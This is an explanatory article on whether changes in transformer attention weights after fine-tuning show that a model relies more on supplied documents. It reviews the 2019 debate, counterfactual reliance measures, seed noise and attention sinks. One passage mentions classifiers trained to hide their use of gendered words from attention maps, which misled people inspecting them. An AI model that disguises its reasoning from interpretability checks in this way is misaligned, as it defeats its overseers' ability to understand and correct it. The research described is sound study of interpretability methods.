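# Can shifts in attention weights show that training changed what a model uses?

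## What are attention weights, and what does it mean for a model to use an input?

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes when it processes a text. They set how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier position. Researchers can read these numbers directly, so they often use them to describe how training changed a model. A typical claim is that after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples), a model puts more attention weight on the documents supplied with a question and therefore relies on them more.

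In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned open-weight Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. One version of each model saw eight relevant documents with every training question, and another saw the questions alone. The documents were single sentences written by a different language model rather than retrieved. At test time, both versions received documents that supported the correct answer, and the researchers measured how much attention went to them. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained with documents gave the test documents significantly more attention than the other version did in layers 4 to 16, in all four subjects. They conclude that models trained with documents "rely more heavily on the supplied context at prediction time".

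Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain what a model does, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that the weights form an explicit map from token to token, and the map looks a little like a record of human reading. This makes it appealing to infer that a model relies on the tokens it attends to. To judge that inference in a particular case, we need to know something about how a model computes the weights, and we need a definition of "rely" that someone could measure.

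### How a model computes attention weights

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

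The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices. From the current vector $x_i$ of token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads. Values are what it copies. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

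The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a matching score, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and scales them to add up to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because the model masks out all later tokens.

Suppose a head has three tokens to read from, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training raises the first score to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens lose attention even though their own scores have not changed, because the weights always sum to 1.

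The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights and passes the sum through an output matrix $W_O$. The model adds the result, together with the results of the other heads, to the token's running vector:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i$$

(Both formulas leave out a normalisation step that does not matter here.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. They also stress that which tokens a head reads from, set by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, is completely separable from what it moves, set by $W_V$ and $W_O$. An attention weight therefore multiplies a value vector, and a large weight can still have little effect on the answer if the vector is small or later layers do not use it.

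Attention to a whole source, such as a document or an image, is the sum of the weights on that source's tokens. Each head in each layer has one such sum for every token the model writes. The largest model that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained from scratch has 24 layers of 24 heads, which gives 576 sums per written token. To say that the model as a whole attends more to its documents, a researcher has to summarise these sums. For their fine-tuned models, Uzunoglu and colleagues averaged each head's sum over answer tokens and test questions and kept the highest average in each layer, since earlier work had found that a few specialised heads retrieve much of the information taken from context. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), a study of fine-tuning with relevant text placed before each target response, instead counts how often the supplied text is the part of the input to which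 a generated token attends most. If one head's attention to the documents rose from 0.2 to 0.3, one of these measures could change while the other stayed the same.

### What training changes

"Weights" can also mean a model's stored parameters, including the matrices above. Training changes these parameters. Attention weights exist only while the model processes a particular text, and they shift after training because the changed parameters produce different vectors.

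Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make a target response more probable, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

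The standard forms of these objectives don't include attention weights. Unless researchers freeze some of the parameters, training can change all four matrices of every head as well as the feed-forward networks, and a shift in attention is one of several by-products. Some researchers do include attention in the objective. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) added a loss term that trained the model to attend to text marked as conflicting, and the weights on that text rose from roughly 0.14–0.23 before training to 0.31–0.61 after.

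### Reliance and the training effect

A model relies on a source to the extent that its output changes when someone changes the content of the source and holds everything else fixed. Let $s$ be the source, $s'$ a replacement with different content, $x$ the rest of the input and $y$ an answer. Reliance is then

$$R = \text{average of } \left[\log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x, s')\right]$$

over a set of test examples. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the original document and 0.2 with the replacement, that example contributes log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. An $R$ of zero means that, on average, the swap made no difference to the answer's log-probability. The quantity is counterfactual in the ordinary sense of the word, because it compares what the model did with what it would have done had the source been different. No attention weight enters into it.

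The published measure closest to $R$ comes from machine translation. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) measures how much more probable the correct translation of a sentence becomes when the model is also given neighbouring sentences. Both probabilities come from the same model, so differences in architecture or training cannot be mistaken for an effect of context. This measure removes the context, whereas $R$ replaces it. The paper's measure correlated only moderately (0.37) with a more tangible sign of use, whether the context turned a wrong pronoun into a right one. The paper also tested hiding random words of the current sentence during training to encourage the model to use the neighbouring sentences. Measured context use increased, and remained higher at test time, when no words were hidden. The paper therefore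 showed that training changed how much the model relied on context, without using attention weights.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) treats use as a yes-or-no question. It replaced a fact in retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model the same question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the original value had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still cited a retrieved passage. Like an attention weight, a citation is a visible sign of use, but here it appeared about as often when the model had not used the passage as when it had.

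The size of $R$ depends on the replacement. For one model in the same study, the share of answers from memory rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates moved from a few years off to more than a century off. A source can also be relevant even when $R$ is low. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, observe that removing a passage may barely affect the output when the model has already learned the same content in training, even if the passage fully supports the answer.

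The effect of training on reliance is the difference between two such measurements:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

with the same inputs, replacements and answers for both checkpoints, that is, for the saved copies of the model from before and after training. This is a stricter quantity than improvement. Imagine that training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 with the right document, and from 0.25 to 0.4 with a misleading one. The model has become better at the task, yet $R$ is log 2 on both occasions and the training effect is zero.

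The "before" term matters as well, as the Qwen3 experiments show. Uzunoglu and colleagues report accuracy with supporting documents and with conflicting ones, which steer the model towards a wrong answer. The gap between the two accuracies is a rough version of $R$. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was 48.9 points before fine-tuning. It rose to 61.9 points after fine-tuning with relevant documents and fell to 36.1 points after fine-tuning on questions alone. The gaps for the two fine-tuned versions therefore differ by almost 26 points, but only about half of that difference is an increase in reliance. Across all five model sizes, the gap grew by 13 to 20 points with documents and shrank by 5 to 23 points without them. The attention comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it shows that the two fine-tuned versions differ but not which of them changed.

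### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement "The model attends more to the documents after training, so it relies on them more" combines three claims, and any of them can be false while another is true.

The plainest is that attention to the source changed. To establish it, researchers run both checkpoints on the same text and compare the weights.

The claim that reliance on the source changed is a different one. The evidence for it is $\Delta R$, which is measured by replacing the source and recording both checkpoints' answers. Attention can rise with no change in reliance. Reliance can also rise while every attention weight stays the same, for instance because training altered the value vectors.

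The third claim is that the change in attention caused the change in reliance. Finding both changes does not show this, because training may have produced them separately. Testing the claim requires an experiment on the attention weights themselves. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. If the trained model lost its extra reliance when run with the original model's patterns, that would be good evidence that the attention shift had caused that reliance.

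*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule behind this separation, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Associations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the next, and counterfactuals about single cases are at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above. A well-controlled training experiment can show that training caused a shift in attention, but the link between that shift and the model's answers remains an association until someone intervenes on the source or on the attention.

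Besides the accuracy gap, Uzunoglu and colleagues report an experiment that goes beyond association. They fine-tuned models with documents, updating only the attention modules or only the feed-forward networks. In all three model sizes tested, the gap between supporting and conflicting documents was 10 to 19 points wider when they updated the attention modules. They call this causal evidence that updates to attention increase reliance on context, which seems right for the modules as a whole. But an attention module also includes each head's value and output matrices, so the heads could have produced the same result by copying different information from the documents, with the attention weights contributing little.

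## What did the debate over attention as explanation establish?

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights show which words a text classifier used to reach its decision. Researchers at the time often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and presented it as the reason for the prediction. The dispute that followed was about single models and did not involve fine-tuning. It still matters for comparing checkpoints, because a rise in attention can be evidence of a rise in use only if attention weights are some evidence of use in each model.

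The models were simpler than a transformer. In most of them, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM read the text in both directions and produced one vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight and summed the weighted states, and a small classifier made a prediction from the sum. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, with one number per word.

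### Changing the weights and watching the prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, tweets, news, medical records, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

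The agreement test compared a ranking of each text's words by attention with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With a BiLSTM, the average τ ranged across datasets and classes from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

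Attention and gradients agreed much more closely in a model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, with an average τ of 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the weaker agreement in BiLSTMs comes from mixing information across words. A BiLSTM's hidden state at the word "waste" can carry information about every other word in the review, so a large weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered.

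Next, they changed the weights while leaving the hidden states alone. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts one word held a large share of the attention, yet shuffling made little difference. They also searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). To measure the difference between the original weights $\alpha$ and the new weights $\tilde\alpha$, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

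$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\tilde\alpha \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \tilde\alpha)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. If the weights on a two-word text change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the JSD is 0.37.

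The search often found alternative weights that were close to the maximum distance from the model's own. In one negative film review, the model's weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output, so a heat map of either set of weights would be misleading. In the medical records for diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction when the model had predicted diabetes, probably because a few words in such records strongly indicate the diagnosis.

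"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth, and that a model's attention layer might never produce the alternative weights that its search found.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith, working independently at about the same time, gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They asked only whether a weight shows the importance of the hidden state it multiplies, not how that hidden state relates to the original words. Their models classified Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. In each trained model, they set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again.

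Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports treating attention as an explanation, but the changes were often tiny. Even where the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In recurrent models that attended over whole sentences, usually ten or fewer, neither removal changed the decision for 84.2% to 89.6% of the test texts, depending on the dataset. This is probably because the texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

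Since one removal did so little, Serrano and Smith kept removing hidden states until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, removing a few of the top-ranked states should flip it. Removing states in order of attention usually took fewer removals than removing them at random. But ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, which ignores how large the weight is, took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (a network that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was.

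In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the result from Jain and Wallace, and it is probably the two papers' most useful finding for anyone working on transformers. Attention weights become less informative about the original words as the model mixes those words together, and a transformer mixes them again in every layer.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with all the others. The search bypassed this computation and picked new weights for each text separately. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one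 output number, which makes its success unsurprising. To show that a real alternative exists, someone would have to train a model that itself produces different weights on every text.

They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique. A prediction can have several explanations, and finding another does not make the first false. If a review says both "waste of time" and "awful", highlighting either gives a fair reason for calling it negative.

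Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own experiments on six binary classification datasets. As a baseline, they trained models with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so that attention could not single out any word. On two news datasets, this barely lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a model does not need attention for its task, shuffling the attention weights will not change its output, so these datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them and kept the other four.

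Then they measured how much attention varies by chance by training eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the attention weights changed surprisingly little from seed to seed. On medical records of patients without diabetes, they changed a lot, so the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

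They also trained the kind of adversary that they had asked for, a model that copies the predictions of an ordinary base model while attending to other words. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the base model. TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference between their predicted probabilities when there are two classes. A larger $\lambda$ gives the adversary more credit for attending differently. This worked on all four datasets. The best adversaries had attention at an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the base model, while their predicted probabilities differed from its predictions by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. They classified about as accurately as the base models. Getting attention to move this far usually cost more in prediction error than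 the text-by-text search had suggested, but different attention with nearly the same predictions was clearly possible in a properly trained model.

The last test took the attention weights from a trained model and used them as fixed weights in a much simpler network, which processes each word separately from its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another network. The table gives F1 scores for the original recurrent model with learned and with uniform attention, and for the simple network with weights from four sources.

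| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned attention | Recurrent model, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, its own learned weights | Simple network, weights from recurrent model | Simple network, weights from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
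| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. On the anemia records they worked well, partly because that adversary's attention was closer to the base model's. So ordinary training puts attention on words that are useful for the task.

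That is good evidence against calling attention weights arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what the recurrent model itself used. The adversarial models kept their accuracy with attention weights that were of little use to a simpler network, presumably because their hidden states still carried information from the words they had stopped attending to. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim otherwise. The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that the existence of such models should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of how a model connects input and output.

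Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later offered a partial defence in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, a common early form of the mechanism, the hidden states with the highest weights also tended to be the most informative, but this ordering did not hold when the weights were close together. Like Serrano and Smith, they compared weights with hidden states, so their result does not extend to the input words.

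### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it.

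A heat map that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but that plausibility isn't evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation. The same caution applies to attention shifts. Anyone would expect a model fine-tuned on documents to attend more to documents, which makes that finding easy to accept.

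They also thought the field was asking for too much. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. On this view, the 2019 experiments show that researchers can't assume attention is faithful without checking it in the model at hand, but they don't show that attention is useless everywhere.

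The survey by Bibal and colleagues covers the debate up to 2022. Both original sides accepted that attention in recurrent classifiers correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. But a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues, which the survey covers, found that several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another, so disagreement with them is a poor reason to reject attention in particular. Researchers still disagreed about whether it matters that other attention weights would have given the same prediction.

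The answer also depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention matters little when a model classifies a single text. But changing the learned weights made performance significantly worse in translation and natural language inference, where the model has to relate one text to another. Answering a question from a supplied document is more like these tasks than like classifying a film review, which is some reason to expect attention to be more informative about documents than the best-known 2019 results suggest.

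The survey describes an experiment on plausibility in which people judged whether the three most attended words in a text were relevant to the prediction, and their judgments agreed closely. It also describes classifiers that researchers trained to hide their use of gendered words from the attention map, which misled people who inspected it. Bibal and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear how to measure faithfulness, and complained that results were hard to compare because different groups used such different tasks and models.

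The evidence is also narrow. The survey's overview lists 22 studies with experiments, apart from the two that began the dispute. It describes nine as including a transformer and only one as using GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as current language models do. Most of the others used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, usually to classify text. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently, and that decision flips would be too crude a measure for a language model, where almost any change can alter the next word.

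### Tests on transformers

Two studies from 2026 examine the question in transformers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models and checked whether behaviour changed too. They focused on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which might relay information along a clause. If this relaying depends on the attention the tokens get, giving them more should help the model use its context. To test this, they added a constant to the matching score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax.

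With the largest constant, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. The paper highlights these as increases of 16% and 24%, but they are relative to small numbers, so only a small part of all attention moved. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from two random seeds.

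Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it. Their design improves on correlation because they confirmed that attention had moved before they looked for an effect. But the result doesn't fully support the conclusion. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", but their only formula for degradation is one for attention, so it isn't clear how directly the experiment measured the models' predictions.

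They did measure behaviour in a separate test. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT-1.3B did this in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5%. They count the gap as evidence that fading attention does not predict retrieval. But attention also faded less in OPT-1.3B, as one would expect if attention mattered for retrieval. At that distance it had fallen by 82% from its level at five tokens, compared with 90% in the LLaMA model. The trend within each model fits that explanation less well. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, attention fell but accuracy rose, from 36% to 84% in OPT-1.3B. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, which could also have affected this trend.

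The other study, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026), gives a cleaner example. Konda trained a small two-layer transformer to decide whether the rank of an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, was 0 or 1. A curve has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is higher. The model received 128 numbers computed from each curve and was right about 99% of the time. The numbers at prime positions (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) determine all the others, so a good solution should concentrate on those.

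Attention did favour the primes. To find out which positions mattered to the output, Konda used activation patching, copying the internal activation at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. A position's score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs' outputs that the copy restores, averaged over 200 pairs of curves.

| Position | Effect of patching | Attention in one first-layer head |
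|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 (largest) | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention in this head. Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Someone reading the heat map would have correctly concluded that the model uses primes but misidentified which ones. The table covers only one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head may have attended more to position 31, and all the effects are small. Still, attention would have misled a researcher who wanted to know whether this model relied on position 11.

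### From one model to two

None of these experiments compared a model before and after fine-tuning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary comes closest, because it involves two trained models with almost the same predictions and very different attention. It shows that a large shift in attention need not come with a change in what the model predicts.

Whether it also shows that attention was unfaithful depends on whether two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that arguments of this type assume they do. If so, a method that explains the two models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. The assumption is doubtful for models that are given documents. Suppose a model answers a question from memory before training and reads the same answer in a document after training. The predictions match but the reasoning differs, and a rise in attention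 to the document would correctly indicate the difference. Replacing the document, as in the definition of reliance, would tell the two cases apart. Wiegreffe and Pinter matched their models on ordinary test texts and made no such replacements, so their result covers predictions but not reliance.

Their seed experiment applies more directly to shifts during training. If two training runs that differ only in the seed produce different attention, a before-and-after shift of the same size may have nothing to do with what the model learned from the training data. Even an adversary with $\lambda$ set to 0, whose training did not reward different attention, had an average JSD of 0.04 to 0.10 from the base model it was copying. For comparison, if a document's share of attention rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and all weights inside and outside it scale in proportion, the JSD is only about 0.007. The two figures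 aren't fully comparable, because some of the chance variation may be between neighbouring words and would cancel out in a total for the whole document. Researchers therefore have to measure chance variation with the same summary that they use for the shift.

Konda provides similar evidence for a transformer, training the number-theory model 50 times with different seeds. Any two of the models gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test curves. All 50 attended more to prime positions than to the rest, but the average ratio per model ranged from 2.1 to 50. In a single head, those ratios would put roughly 40% and 94% of the attention on primes. If the models at these two extremes had been one model before and after further training, the shift in attention would have looked enormous, even though the answers hardly changed.

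For a fine-tuning study, the remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning. Let $A_0$ be the starting model's attention to a source, and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the attention in $n$ copies fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The estimated shift and its standard error are

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i - A_0, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Suppose attention to the documents starts at 0.20, and five fine-tuned copies end at 0.24, 0.31, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.19. The average shift is 0.048 and the standard error 0.021. The ratio of about 2.3 falls short of the 2.78 that a conventional 5% test requires with five runs. A researcher who had trained only the second copy would have reported a rise of more than half, and one who had trained only the fifth would have reported a slight fall.

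The size of the noise will depend on the model. The recurrent classifiers and the number-theory transformers all started from random parameters, whereas fine-tuned copies share a starting checkpoint and will probably differ less. The noise can also depend on the inputs. In the diabetes records, attention varied much more between seeds for patients without the disease than for those with it. A noise estimate from one set of documents may therefore be too low for another.

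## Why can attention to a source change without the model relying on it more?

Even if researchers repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and rule out chance as the cause of the model's increased attention to its documents, the model may rely on them no more than before. An attention weight is one factor in a longer calculation, and training changes the other factors too.

An invented example shows the arithmetic for a single head. The amount the head adds to the correct answer's logit is its attention weight on the document multiplied by the logits it adds per unit of attention. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.) The logits added per unit of attention depend on the value vectors and on what the model does with them afterwards. The last column shows the head's contribution to reliance, which is the amount it adds with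 the original document minus the amount it adds with a replacement.

| | Weight on document | Logits per unit of attention | Added with original | Added with replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After training, version A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After training, version B | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| After training, version C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

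In version A, attention has doubled but each unit of attention contributes half as much, so the total contribution is unchanged. In version B, the contribution has doubled but attention hasn't changed. In version C, both have doubled, but the head would add the same amount whatever the document said. It might be responding to the presence of a document rather than to its content. Deleting the document would then change the output, but rewriting it would not.

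### The size of what a head copies

Training can produce versions A and B by changing a head's value and output matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose measuring the length, or norm, of the vector that a head actually adds for each token:

$$\|a_{ij} W_O v_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

They tested this on BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the norm $\|W_O v_j\|$ typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the weight alone was not badly wrong for most tokens. The exception was the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, which received very large weights but had very short vectors. The two tended to offset each other (rank correlation −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than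 rare ones, a difference that barely showed in the attention weights.

Some fine-tuning methods produce version B by design. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) describes training only the value vectors of image tokens. In the layer being trained, the attention weights stay exactly the same while the head's output changes. Multiplying a value vector by some number has the same effect as multiplying its attention weight by that number, except that the weights no longer have to sum to 1. (Weights in later layers can still shift, since those layers now receive different vectors.)

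Ordinary fine-tuning may do something similar. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning ability depends mainly on the output matrices, which attention maps don't show. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that attention changed very little overall, even where noisy training data had damaged the model, although the most damaging kind of noise usually came with the largest changes in attention.

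Weighting attention by the norm takes little computation and would detect version A if the vectors had become shorter. But a long vector can point in a direction unrelated to the answer. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also takes direction into account, by comparing each token's vector with the head's output. On a set of school mathematics problems, its scores predicted the damage from removing tokens better than raw or value-weighted attention did. Neither method detects version C, because both measure what a head copies from one document without testing whether a different document would have supplied something else.

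### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a great deal of attention but contribute very little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines them by this mismatch. The most common sink is the first token of the text, often a special start marker. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt.

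The likely reason is that a head often has nothing useful to add but must still distribute its attention across tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors at the sink, the token that receives this spare attention, were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head.

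This matters a lot for system prompts, which usually come first. A researcher who adds up the attention to a system prompt may mostly be measuring the sink, and a rise in that total could mean that more heads are idle.

Some image tokens, which each represent part of an image, also act as sinks. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues found that some image tokens in models such as LLaVA-1.5, mostly in the background, received high attention whatever word the model was processing. Blocking the text from attending to them hardly affected performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it a lot. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that such tokens are nearly identical from one image to the next, with a similarity above 0.95 even before the first layer of the language model. A head that attends to them therefore gets very little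 information about the particular image.

Kang and colleagues offer a simple correction: calculate the share of attention to an image that goes to tokens that are not sinks. If training raises attention to the image from 0.30 to 0.45 while this share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, attention to the informative part of the image falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.225.

Some sinks do contribute to the output, however. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that sink values are small but structured, and add a shared bias to the tokens that attend to them. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images without writing text. Some sinks had values near zero, and setting them to exactly zero changed little. Others had values of normal size and added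 much the same vector to every position. Setting those to zero changed the model's final representations substantially, but replacing them with sink values from another image had a much smaller effect. This second kind is close to version C, because the head adds something that matters but depends little on the image.

### Weights that have to sum to one

Sinks exist largely because softmax weights have to sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained small models on a task in which a head needs to act only at a trigger token. With softmax, nearly all the attention at other positions went to the first token. When the weights didn't have to sum to 1, the model was about as accurate and formed no sink.

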